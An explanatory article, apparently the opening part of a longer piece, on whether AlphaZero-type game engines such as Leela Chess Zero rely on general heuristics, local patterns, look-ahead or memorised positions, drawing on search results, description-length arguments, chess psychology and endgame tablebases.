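# Do learned game-playing systems such as AlphaZero rely on general heuristics or on memorised positions?

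## How does an AlphaZero-type system choose a move?

AlphaZero is a computer program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that it lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Much of its skill must therefore lie in what it learned rather than in the volume of its calculation. People disagree about what it learned. Some hold that AlphaZero and its successors have found general heuristics, meaning rules that can be stated briefly and that give good moves in a wide range of positions, including ones absent from the training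 games. Others hold that these systems have a very large stock of particular cases, closer to a database than to a theory of the game, and that no short description of it exists. Either kind of knowledge could produce the same moves in most games, so experiments are needed to settle the dispute, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing which part of the system chose the move.

### The network

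An AlphaZero-type system has two parts, a neural network and a search that calls on it. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The input *s* is a position, which includes the pieces on the board and anything else the rules require, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. AlphaZero's input also includes the seven previous positions. The output **p** gives each legal move a probability. The output *v* is a single number that estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. The part that produces **p** is called the policy network and the part that produces *v* is called the value network, although they share most of their layers and split only near the end.

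Computing **p** and *v* takes one pass through the network, which uses a fixed amount of arithmetic for every position and does not try out moves. AlphaZero has no opening book or endgame tablebase (a database of exact results for positions with few pieces), both of which conventional engines use, so any positions it has memorised are stored in θ.

### The search

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The name comes from older versions that finished each line with random moves; AlphaZero uses its value network instead. For every move *a* from every position in the search tree, the program stores the probability *P(a)* from the policy network, the number of visits *N(a)*, and the mean value *Q(a)* of the positions evaluated after that move.

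1. Selection. Starting from the position on the board, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

$$Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+N(a)}$$

until it comes to a position that it has not yet evaluated. Here *T* is the number of visits to all the moves from the same position, added together. The first term rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The second rewards moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom visited, and it shrinks as the visits to a move accumulate. The factor *C* sets the balance between the terms; in AlphaZero it grows slowly with the number of visits, by a logarithmic formula that *Chess AI* (2021) sets out.

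2. Expansion. The program adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.

3. Evaluation. One pass through the network supplies the probabilities for those entries and a value *v* for the position. If the game has ended there, the program takes the result from the rules and leaves the network out of it.

4. Updating. The value travels back along the path to the root, changing sign at every step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. At each move on the path the program adds 1 to *N* and adds *v* to a running total *W*, and the new mean, in the notation of *AlphaViT* (2024), is *Q = W/N*.

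When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

A small calculation shows how much the policy network's probabilities affect the search. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, to which the policy network assigns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Suppose also that *C* is 1.5, the favoured move keeps a mean value of 0.10, and an unvisited move counts as 0. The search then spends nearly 80 simulations on the favoured move before it first tries the other. If the other move wins outright, a search of 50 simulations will miss it, but one of several hundred will find it.

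Silver and colleagues also suggest why the search works despite errors in the network's evaluations. Conventional engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes a single evaluation up to the root, and that evaluation may be the one with the largest error in the tree. MCTS averages many evaluations, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. An engine that uses MCTS can therefore choose well even when a single network evaluation of the position is poor.

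### Learning from self-play

The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays both sides of a game, running a search at every move. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move. Each search produces a distribution, **π**, which gives each legal move's share of the visits, so a move with 600 of 800 visits has an entry of 0.75. During training the program picks its moves at random in proportion to **π** and adds noise to the policy network's probabilities at the root, so that the games cover a wider range of positions. When the game ends, the rules determine its result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.

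Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second is smallest when the policy network's probabilities match the search's visit counts. The third, scaled by a small constant *c*, penalises large parameters, which slightly limits overfitting to chance features of particular games. The next round of self-play uses the new parameters immediately.

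So the policy network learns to produce in one pass the move probabilities that the search needed 800 passes to work out, and the next search can use these better probabilities to improve on them again. This process uses no human games. The loss does not require the network to learn a short rule. Any setting of θ that predicts visit counts and results well is acceptable, whether it encodes a principle or a large number of individual cases.

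The scale of training puts some limit on how many positions the network could memorise. For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps on batches of 4,096 positions drawn from 44 million games, which makes about 2.9 billion training samples. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give the size of AlphaZero's network as 27.6 million parameters, or roughly one for every hundred samples. That is too few to store every training position separately, but plenty to store the most common positions and patterns that cover families of similar ones.

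### The systems

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders know it from DeepMind's papers and from work done with DeepMind's cooperation. Most independent research uses two open-source programs that follow the same method. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) plays chess. KataGo, which David Wu began, plays Go, and its networks come in a range of sizes.

Leela's older networks are convolutional, which means that each layer combines information from neighbouring squares and distant squares interact only after several layers. Its newer ones are transformers, in which any two squares can exchange information at every layer. Researchers studying Leela's internals have mostly used a 15-layer transformer called T82. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives its size as about 95 million parameters, while *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural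 networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives about 109 million for a slightly retrained version. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional. This is probably a mistake, because their description matches the transformer's depth and width, and both papers report that its first choices solve 88.6% of the same 10,000 puzzles.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent Leela transformer, with 191 million parameters, on a fixed collection of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. This skips the compute-intensive self-play loop but keeps the same training targets, which are visit counts and game results.

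Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers with 9 to 270 million parameters on Stockfish's evaluations of moves in human games, rather than through self-play. These models choose moves without search. Results on them are evidence about what a network of this type can learn, but weaker evidence about what it learns from self-play.

### Elo ratings, centipawn loss and puzzles

An Elo rating measures playing strength from game results. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 above about 91%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. In fast games on the website Lichess, the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people.

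Centipawn loss measures how much a single move worsens a position. An engine, usually Stockfish, evaluates the position after the best move and after the move played, and the loss is the difference in hundredths of a pawn. The same loss matters less when one side is far ahead. By Lichess's conversion, losing 100 centipawns from an equal position lowers the chance of winning by about 9 percentage points, while losing 100 from a lead of 1,000 lowers it by about one. An engine that wins slowly in a won endgame can therefore accumulate a large centipawn loss without putting the win at risk.

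A chess puzzle is a position, normally from a real game, with one clearly best line of play. Most studies count it as solved only if the player finds every move of that line, though some score only the first move. Puzzles are not a representative sample of chess positions, because the winning move is often a sacrifice, which would lose in most other positions. This makes puzzles useful for finding cases where a player's habits lead to the wrong move.

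### Raw policy against search

"Leela found the move" can refer to at least three ways of choosing a move. The raw policy is the policy network's first choice, played without any search. The full engine adds MCTS. Between these, the program can use the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then play the move with the best result. Papers often call this third method play without search, but it looks one move ahead and takes 20 or 30 passes through the network instead of one.

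The table gives Elo ratings and the share of puzzles solved. The first two rows come from Ruoss and colleagues and the last two from Monroe and colleagues, who tied their rating scale to the earlier one. These ratings are not comparable with human players' ratings.

| Network | Parameters | Raw policy | Value network, one move ahead | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 1777; 56.1% | 1992; 82.0% | 2470; 95.6% |
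| Leela T82 | about 95 million | 2292; 88.6% | 2418; 95.9% | 2858; 99.6% |
| Leela, older convolutional | 195 million | 2096; 82.1% | 2168; 92.5% | – |
| Leela, recent transformer | 191 million | 2374; 93.5% | 2466; 97.2% | – |

Search adds almost 700 Elo points to AlphaZero's raw policy, enough to score about 98% of the points against that policy alone. Without search, the policy fails on nearly half of the puzzles. Leela's raw policies are much stronger. Network size does not account for the difference, since the two networks in the last two rows have almost the same number of parameters but differ by 278 Elo points.

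*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a Lichess account that played only the raw policy of a Leela network and reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, well above most amateurs but clearly below the best professionals. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) claims grandmaster level for the raw policy of BT4, another Leela transformer. It reports that BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, but the match was too short and the opponent too weak to establish grandmaster strength.

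Sandmann and colleagues give the clearest demonstration of how search corrects the network's errors. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which T82's raw policy picks the wrong move. With a search budget of one node (one position in the search tree), the engine plays the raw policy's choice, so it solves none of them. It finds the right first move in 53.7% of the puzzles at 8 nodes, 92.0% at 128 and 99.1% at 2,048. Anyone who tested only the full engine on a normal budget would have seen almost no errors and might have credited the network with knowledge that its first choice does not show. However, Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network already had the solution and the network could continue correctly once given the first move. Search probably takes longer to correct other kinds of errors.

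Some of what the search contributes is not learned. The search applies the rules exactly, so it finds a checkmate three moves away as reliably in a bizarre position as in a familiar one, provided that it reaches it. A test on unfamiliar positions that reports only the full engine's results therefore does not separate learned knowledge from calculation.

Search can also miss a winning move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and in 49 of them it put most of its visits on another move, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins. In most of these, the value network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely explored it. A wrong probability from the policy network delays the engine somewhat, but if the value network also misjudges the line, the engine may need to search far more positions before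 it finds any that contradict that evaluation.

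## What would count as a general heuristic, and what as memorisation?

Chess knowledge comes in at least four kinds: memorised positions, local patterns, general heuristics, and algorithms such as look-ahead. A choice between general heuristics and memorised positions is therefore too coarse, because much of what a strong player knows is neither. Knowing when to give up a bishop for the pawn in front of a castled king, for example, is a local pattern. The idea works in a great many positions, so it is not a memorised position, but it is useless in most, so it is hardly a general heuristic. A player can also find a good move by calculation, with no stored knowledge of the position. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) discusses examples of all four kinds, although it does not sort them in this way.

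### Four kinds of knowledge

A memorised position helps only when that exact position occurs. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every possible position, but dismissed it as unfeasible. He did recommend storing perhaps a few hundred standard openings, which the machine would follow until the opponent did something else. One entry might cover the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 and give the reply 3...a6. If a single black pawn stood on a different square, the entry would not apply, and the machine would have to find its move another way.

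The bishop sacrifice on h7 is a local pattern. White's bishop takes the pawn next to the castled black king, the king recaptures, and White attacks with a knight on g5 and a queen on h5. The idea carries over to other positions whatever stands on the far side of the board, but only if White's knight and queen can reach their squares and Black has no piece ready to defend h7. Shannon expected such conditions to be a serious obstacle for programmers. He wrote that a person can pick up the idea from one or two examples, but a computer would need an explicit statement of the situation with every limitation and special case.

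General heuristics apply across most of the game. The best known is the scale of piece values, on which a queen is worth about 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. Shannon combined several heuristics into a formula for evaluating a position *P*:

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta_{\text{kings}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queens}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rooks}} + 3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishops}} + \Delta_{\text{knights}}) + \Delta_{\text{pawns}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{moves}} + \dots$$

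Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. "Weak" is the number of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, counting a pawn twice if it has two of these faults, and "Moves" is the number of legal moves. The formula gives a number for any position, including positions that nobody has ever seen, but it is often wrong. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, it puts one side a queen ahead, so Shannon restricted it to quiet positions. He also thought that counterexamples could probably be found to any chess principle. A general heuristic can therefore be inexact, as long as it is short and gives good moves more often than not over a wide range of positions.

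An algorithm such as look-ahead contains no facts about particular positions. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always chooses the best reply, White's moves lead to evaluations of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. The same procedure works in every position, though it is limited by the amount of calculation it needs. AlphaZero's programmers supplied one such procedure, MCTS. It is a separate question whether the network has learned another that it carries out within a single pass.

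The borders between these kinds are not sharp. Adding conditions to a general heuristic narrows the range of positions it covers, and with enough conditions it becomes a local pattern. "Put rooks on open files" is somewhere in between. Some researchers describe Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, as a "bag of heuristics", but most of the rules they mean depend on particular squares and would count as local patterns here.

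We can rarely tell from a single good move what kind of knowledge produced it. A network that sacrifices a bishop on h7 may have been trained on that exact position, may be responding to the arrangement of pieces around the king, or may have calculated the checkmate.

### Description length

Both sides of the dispute make claims about how long a description of the learned strategy would have to be. The description length of a strategy is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it. If σ(*s*) is the move that the strategy σ chooses in position *s*, then

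$$K(\sigma) = \min\{\,|p| : p(s) = \sigma(s)\ \text{for every position}\ s\,\}$$

where |*p*| is the length of program *p* in some fixed programming language. The choice of language matters little for long descriptions, because a translator from one language to another adds only a constant number of bits.

In some games, a strategy can be much shorter than a list of positions. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives a rule for telling who is winning. You write the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by reducing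 the pile of 3 to 1. Five piles of up to 1,000 matches each have about 10<sup>15</sup> positions, and the same short rule covers all of them. Shannon doubted, without offering a proof, that chess would ever have such a simple and exact rule, because the rules of chess are arbitrary and complicated.

A program that carries out a strategy puts an upper bound on the strategy's description length. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which played king and rook against king and forced checkmate against any defence. The shortest description of a winning strategy for that ending is therefore no longer than the machine's rules.

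AlphaZero's network also gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe its raw policy. Its 27.6 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up about 883 million bits, or 110 megabytes, and reproducing the policy requires only these and a short program to run the network. A table of the policy's choice in each of 10<sup>43</sup> positions would need about 5 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits, since picking one of 30 legal moves takes about five bits. The network is more than 10<sup>34</sup> times shorter than this table and roughly a million times longer than Shannon's formula, so whether it counts as compact or enormous depends on the comparison.

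Lower bounds on description length are much harder to get. Running every shorter program may not show that none of them works, because some never stop and no general procedure identifies which. No program can compute description lengths in general. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings of bits in order, find the first whose description length is over a million bits, and print it. But that program would itself be a description of the string only a little over 10,000 bits long, which contradicts the string's description length being over a million bits.

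If people haven't found a short rule for some part of chess, that is weak evidence that none exists. They may have looked in the wrong place, or the rule may use concepts nobody has thought of.

The definition needs a limit on running time, because the dispute is about whether a strategy can be both short and quick to use. The limit could be the amount of arithmetic in one pass through the network, or the few minutes a person has at the board. Without a limit, a program that tries every continuation to the end of the game and works backwards is a very short description of perfect chess. Shannon put the number of variations at 10<sup>120</sup>, so the program would never finish in practice. AlphaZero's network also has a short description, namely the training program and its random seeds, although running it took 5,000 specialised processors for the self-play games alone. Neither description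 would settle the dispute. A time limit also makes description length computable in principle, since one can stop any program that overruns, but there are about 10<sup>301</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, which is too many to check.

### The counting argument

AlphaZero could have memorised only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions. It trained on about 2.9 billion sampled positions, based on figures from Silver and colleagues, while Shannon estimated that roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions are possible. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, Tromp gives a more recent estimate, made by drawing two million positions at random and determining, with others' help, which of them a legal game could reach. Even on Shannon's lower figure, training sampled only about one position in every 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>.

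This comparison somewhat overstates how large a lookup table must be, because a table for practical play could leave out positions that no sensible game would reach. Suppose the table needs only one reply to each move by the opponent, and the opponent has only two sensible moves each turn. A game of 40 moves can then go in 2<sup>40</sup> ways, or about 1.1 trillion, which is over 380 times the number of training samples. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which reduces this number, but three sensible moves a turn would raise it to about 10<sup>19</sup>.

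The network's 883 million bits are only about 0.3 bits per training sample. A table entry needs about 143 bits to identify one position among 10<sup>43</sup> and another five for the move, so a table the same size as the network would hold about 6 million positions, or 0.2% of the samples. A cleverer table that stores only the moves would hold about 180 million positions, but it would return an arbitrary move for every position outside the table. Both figures are based on the assumption that training can use every bit of every parameter, which is surely too generous.

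AlphaZero also had little chance to memorise most positions. Training sampled an average of about 65 positions from each of the 44 million self-play games. If those games averaged 80 positions, training used each position less than once on average. The starting position and the main opening lines recur in a large share of games, so training used them many times, but a typical middlegame position came up once or not at all. If AlphaZero memorised positions, they were probably mostly from the opening, with some from simple endgames.

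Ruoss and colleagues measured how many positions from new games were already in their largest training set, which has about 530 million boards from ten million human games. In 1,000 games from another month, 14.7% of the boards were in the training set, or about nine of the roughly 62 boards each game contributed. Most of them came from very early in the game. Among their puzzles the share was 1.33%. A program that relied on memorised positions would have run out of them soon after the opening, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain how well their networks play.

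That conclusion seems right for memorised positions, but not for local patterns. A new board may differ from a training board only by a pawn on the far side, and a pattern learned from the old board would work equally well on the new one. A count of exact matches cannot detect this. The huge number of positions also does not imply a huge number of patterns, since a pattern that fits one position in a million covers 10<sup>37</sup> of Shannon's 10<sup>43</sup> positions. The arithmetic therefore rules out a literal lookup table for whole games, but a network could still consist almost entirely of local patterns, provided that training found the right ones.

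### How many patterns does a chess master know?

Psychologists have tried to count the patterns that chess players remember, which gives some idea of how many might be enough for strong play. Chase and Simon (1973) built on experiments in which players saw a position for a few seconds and then set it up again from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game. Their advantage disappeared when the same number of pieces stood on random squares, so it did not come from better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remember a position as a handful of chunks.

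In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated how many chunks a master knows. According to Gobet, in *Chunks*, they used computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation to arrive at about 50,000. People usually quote this number, although Simon and Gilmartin gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000. Shannon had earlier supposed that a master knows "hundreds or perhaps thousands" of standard situations and manoeuvres. The two estimates need not conflict, since what a player would call one manoeuvre may correspond to many chunks on different squares.

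The estimate of 50,000 is a rough extrapolation from how well people recall positions, which is not the same as how well they play them. Gobet and Simon later found that strong players do have a small advantage in recalling random boards. They explained this with the same theory, arguing that a player who knows more chunks will find a few of them on a random board by chance. Other psychologists objected that the theory gives too little weight to how well strong players calculate ahead, so there was already disagreement about whether human players rely on pattern recognition or look-ahead.

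Masters also memorise positions literally, mainly in the opening. An analysis of 76,562 games from 2008 measured how long players followed known sequences of moves, and estimated that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. That total should not simply be added to the 50,000 chunks. *Information content of chess positions* (1977), a study of how much knowledge a given standard of play requires, warned that different types of chess knowledge have to be considered separately, such as what a player has read in books and what they have learned over the board.

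If AlphaZero's network divided its parameters evenly among 50,000 patterns, each pattern would get about 550. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because networks usually share parameters between patterns and nobody knows whether 550 would be enough. A human master with 50,000 chunks, 100,000 opening moves, a few dozen maxims and some ability to calculate combines all four kinds of knowledge, and few people would say that such a player relies only on memorisation. Similarly, finding a large stock of patterns in a network would not show that it lacks general heuristics.

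### Who holds which view

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reported evidence that AlphaZero's network acquires human chess concepts during training. Since AlphaZero trained without human games, it could not have copied the concepts from people.

Mini (2022) writes in *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* that this result has implications for the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners facing the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Mini was struck that a system without human data had settled on relatively interpretable abstractions. This partly supports the view that AlphaZero's knowledge is general, but a network can represent a general concept such as material and still apply it with thousands of local exceptions, each of which changes the choice of move in one family of positions.

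In a LessWrong discussion of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, one commenter expected some overlap with human concepts, because people are not that bad at chess and the best grandmasters often agree with AlphaZero's moves. But the commenter also argued that as a system gets better at a narrow task, its play may after some point become less human and harder to explain. The commenter gave the example of an endgame database, whose moves a person can often describe in familiar terms, such as exposing the king. Then it produces a small king move whose only justification is that it wins, perhaps because of where one piece will stand 20 moves later. The commenter wrote that such cases offer only "brute facts" and nothing to interpret.

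The example shows that perfect moves can lack any explanation a person would recognise, but not that AlphaZero's moves do. A database can store every result of an exhaustive calculation, whereas a network has to fit its knowledge into a limited number of parameters, which puts some pressure on it to find regularities. The argument is also about what tends to happen as play improves, and a network that is still far from perfect may not have reached the point where its moves can no longer be explained.

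On the opposing view, strong play in unfamiliar positions is evidence of generalisation. Ruoss and colleagues argue this way when they call their networks' accuracy on new boards "highly non-trivial generalization". Silver and colleagues make a related claim, that AlphaZero had mastered a wide range of chess, based on its success in 100-game matches against Stockfish started from each of the 12 most popular human openings. But AlphaZero had played all of these openings frequently during self-play, so the matches show how much it had learned but not how it would cope with something new. The matches also used the full engine, whose search would have helped in any opening.

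Another commenter in the same discussion suggested looking at how AlphaZero's performance changes during training. If it learned concepts one at a time, as a beginner learns to control the centre, its performance on certain types of puzzle should jump when it acquires the relevant concept. This is a reasonable test, but a smooth curve would be ambiguous. A network that learned thousands of local patterns in separate small steps would produce a smooth curve, and so might one that gradually learned to apply a single heuristic more reliably.

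### What each kind of knowledge predicts

The table lists the results we would expect from six kinds of test if a network relied on only one kind of knowledge. A real network may well rely on several kinds, and on different ones in the opening and the endgame. The predictions are for the network without MCTS, because a programmed search calculates ahead regardless of what the network has learned. In a solved endgame, a tablebase gives the true result of every position. Games with a short solution, such as Nim, have a known rule that gives perfect play. An adversarial opponent looks specifically for the system's weaknesses, even if that makes it play badly against everyone else.

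| Test | Memorised positions | Local patterns | General heuristics | Look-ahead within the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved endgames | Perfect in positions from training, close to guesswork in the rest | Accurate in common types of position, with errors where a small detail changes the result | About equally accurate in common and rare positions, with errors at the exceptions to the heuristic | Accurate when the win is a few moves away, with more errors as the distance grows |
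| Unfamiliar positions | Skill disappears at once | Skill remains where familiar arrangements of pieces remain, and fades as they become fewer | Skill falls only slightly | Skill falls only slightly, as long as the pieces move in the usual way |
| Frequency of positions | Accuracy depends on how often the exact position occurred | Accuracy depends on how often similar positions occurred | Rare positions improve together with common ones | Accuracy depends on the depth of calculation required, and hardly on frequency |
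| Games with a short solution | Correct only if the game is small enough to cover in training | Mostly correct, with scattered errors that increase in larger versions of the game | Correct in every size of the game, once the network finds the rule | Correct near the end of the game, unreliable far from it |
| Adversarial opponents | Any unusual move is enough to cause trouble | Certain arrangements beat the system repeatedly, and retraining on one leaves others open | One weakness works in many different positions, and correcting the heuristic removes it everywhere | Only traps deeper than the calculation succeed |
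| Internal analysis | Activity that is specific to single positions | Many components that each respond to a particular arrangement on particular squares | A few quantities, such as material, that affect the choice of move across the whole game | Representations of future moves, which alter the present move when researchers disrupt them |

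## Are there positions for which no short strategy exists?

Any single position has a short strategy, because a few bits are enough to record its best move. The question is therefore meaningful only for a family of positions, such as every arrangement of king and rook against king. If perfect play in some family has no short description, no network can learn one, and any large stock of memorised cases in a network would be due to the game rather than to a failure of training. Endings with few pieces are the best place to look for such families, because tablebases give the true result of every position in them.

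### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build a tablebase by a method called retrograde analysis. To find White's wins, the program lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with each side to move, and labels them in rounds:

1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate as lost for Black.
2. It marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black.
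3. It marks a position with Black to move as lost if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. Suppose Black's king is on c8, White's king on c6 and White's queen on h7, with Black to move. Black has only two legal moves, Kb8 and Kd8, and White's queen answers with checkmate on b7 or d7 respectively, so the program marks the position as lost. In the next round it marks the position with White's king on c5 and White to move as won, because Kc6 reaches the lost position. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

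The table gives the size of tablebases in Syzygy, the most widely used format. The last column is the size divided by the number of positions.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size | Bits per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 KB | 0.56 |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB | 0.27 |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | 0.34 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 0.35 |
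| 8 (estimate) | 38,000 trillion | 2,000 TB | 0.42 |

The compressed tables take close to a third of a bit per position for endings with four to seven pieces. Compression exploits some regularity in the positions, but the saving per position doesn't grow with the number of pieces. About half of the space for seven pieces stores the results, and the rest stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move. An older set of tables that gives the exact number of moves to checkmate takes 140 TB for the same positions, so the length of a description depends heavily on what it has to reproduce.

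Whether a short strategy exists also depends on the game. According to Garrido Merchán's *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), the checkers solution database stores 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. That is about 0.05 bits per position, less than a third of what the results alone take up in seven-piece chess.

### Endings that people can explain

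With king and rook against king, White can force checkmate in at most 16 moves. A player who follows a simple plan will take longer but still win. The rook confines the black king to part of the board, White's king approaches, and together they shrink the area until the black king is on the edge. Torres y Quevedo's 1914 machine won this endgame using a few mechanical rules.

King and pawn against king also has well-known rules, but they are less complete. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, count about 81,650 positions with White to move, of which White wins 76.5%. Many wins are easy. With Black to move, in 75.7% of White's wins the black king is too far away to catch the pawn, so White only has to advance it. With White to move, 83% of the wins take five moves or fewer, and only 111 positions need more than 15.

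A few short rules cover most of the ending of king and pawn against king, but the exceptions take up most of a complete description. With White's king on d1, White's pawn on c3, Black's king on f8 and White to move, Kc2 wins and Kd2 draws. Players explain the difference by the opposition, a rule about which king must give way when the two face each other. Yet programmers who tried to write complete rules for this ending found, as Haworth and Velliste put it, "a residue of positions repeatedly escaping classification by a growing set of rules." Even a master rated 2342 missed a win in this ending.

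### Two bishops against a knight

For more than a century, players believed that a knight could usually hold a draw against two bishops. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position, with the knight guarding its king near a corner, that they thought White could not break. In the 1980s Ken Thompson computed a database of the ending, which showed that the bishops generally win, though they may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. The rules allowed only 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and in 1988 the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 for this ending and several others, but it withdrew the exceptions four years later.

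The long wins have a common plan. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish's code, describes it in two sentences. All the long wins pass through a defensive position of the kind Kling and Horwitz recommended. White needs several moves to force Black out of the corner, and must then play precisely to stop Black from setting up the same defence in another corner. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed the defensive position in 1981 as unresolved, though "probably a draw", but White wins it in 45 moves.

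John Roycroft, a British authority on composed endgame studies, tried to learn the ending from Thompson's database in a project with the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie. He studied it for a long time but did not master it. A student can look up any position in a database but won't find an explanation there, and so has to guess which features of the position made the move correct.

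Jan Timman had better study material and more success. According to *A Database as a Second*, he and Speelman adjourned a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to this ending. Timman prepared from published articles on the computer analysis, then won. One game between two grandmasters is weak evidence about a whole ending, but it suggests that an explanation can give a player much of the database's practical value, even if it doesn't give the best move in every position.

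Other endings seem harder to explain. The longest known win with six pieces takes 262 moves to checkmate. With seven pieces the record is 549 moves, which researchers found in 2012 while completing the first set of seven-piece tables. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner would.

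A long win can have a short description, however. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving ten discs from one peg to another takes 1,023 moves, but a child can learn the rule that generates them. The 549-move win seems to have no short description because nobody can explain what most of its moves are for.

### Turning tablebases into rules

J. Ross Quinlan was among the first to have a computer extract the rules. In *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games* (1983), he used ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples. A decision tree classifies a position through a series of questions, such as whether a piece is under attack. The tests came from the ending of king and rook against king and knight. Michie (1982) notes that chess masters recognise the patterns easily, but that they are "effectively impossible to program" by hand.

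Michie also mentions an alternative to the trees, a look-up table with 428 entries, one for each distinct combination of features. Four pieces can stand on a chessboard in about 15 million ways, so most of the compression came from the features, before ID3 built any tree. The trees also recognised only certain patterns, which is much less than playing the whole ending. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) reports a similar saving for a Chinese board game, where a decision tree built on chosen features takes less space than the full tablebase for up to four pieces.

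Gomboc and Shelton, in *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization*, gave their program almost no chess knowledge. They wrote each position as a string of bits, one for the side to move and six for the square of each piece, and let the program replace bits with "don't care" wherever the result stayed the same. Each resulting string is a rule that covers many positions. King and bishop against king, which is always a draw, shrinks to a single rule. The six endings with two or three pieces began with 194,602 rules, and a first round of merging reduced them to 29,920.

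The rules reproduced the correct result in all ten million four-piece positions that Gomboc and Shelton sampled. But for endings with two to four pieces, the files of rules took up 47% more space than recompressed Syzygy tables. Exact rules are possible, but when they are written in terms of individual squares, there are far too many for anyone to learn. The vocabulary matters a great deal because a short English phrase can describe the distance between two kings, while rules about individual squares have to cover each case separately.

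Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Ivan Bratko and colleagues wanted rules that a student could use. They chose king, bishop and knight against king, which White wins but many players find difficult. They used machine learning to derive rules from the tablebase, asked a chess expert to explain the examples that the rules got wrong, and combined the rules with a shallow search. This produced a prioritised list of goals, such as driving Black's king towards a corner of the bishop's colour. A player who follows these goals doesn't need to find the quickest checkmate.

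Ordinary chess teaching also accepts a slower win in exchange for a method people can understand. Exeter Chess Club's *How to mate with Bishop and Knight* works through a win in 20 moves, showing how the bishop and knight close off the king's escape squares. It acknowledges that a database might find a faster win, but calls the database's moves "mysterious."

### Compressing tablebases with neural networks

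A neural network can also shorten a tablebase, if its parameters take up less space than the results it predicts. Haworth and Velliste tried this with king and pawn against king. They gave each network the squares of the pieces, along with features that players use, including the distances between pieces and a rough test for the opposition. Each network predicted a win or a draw.

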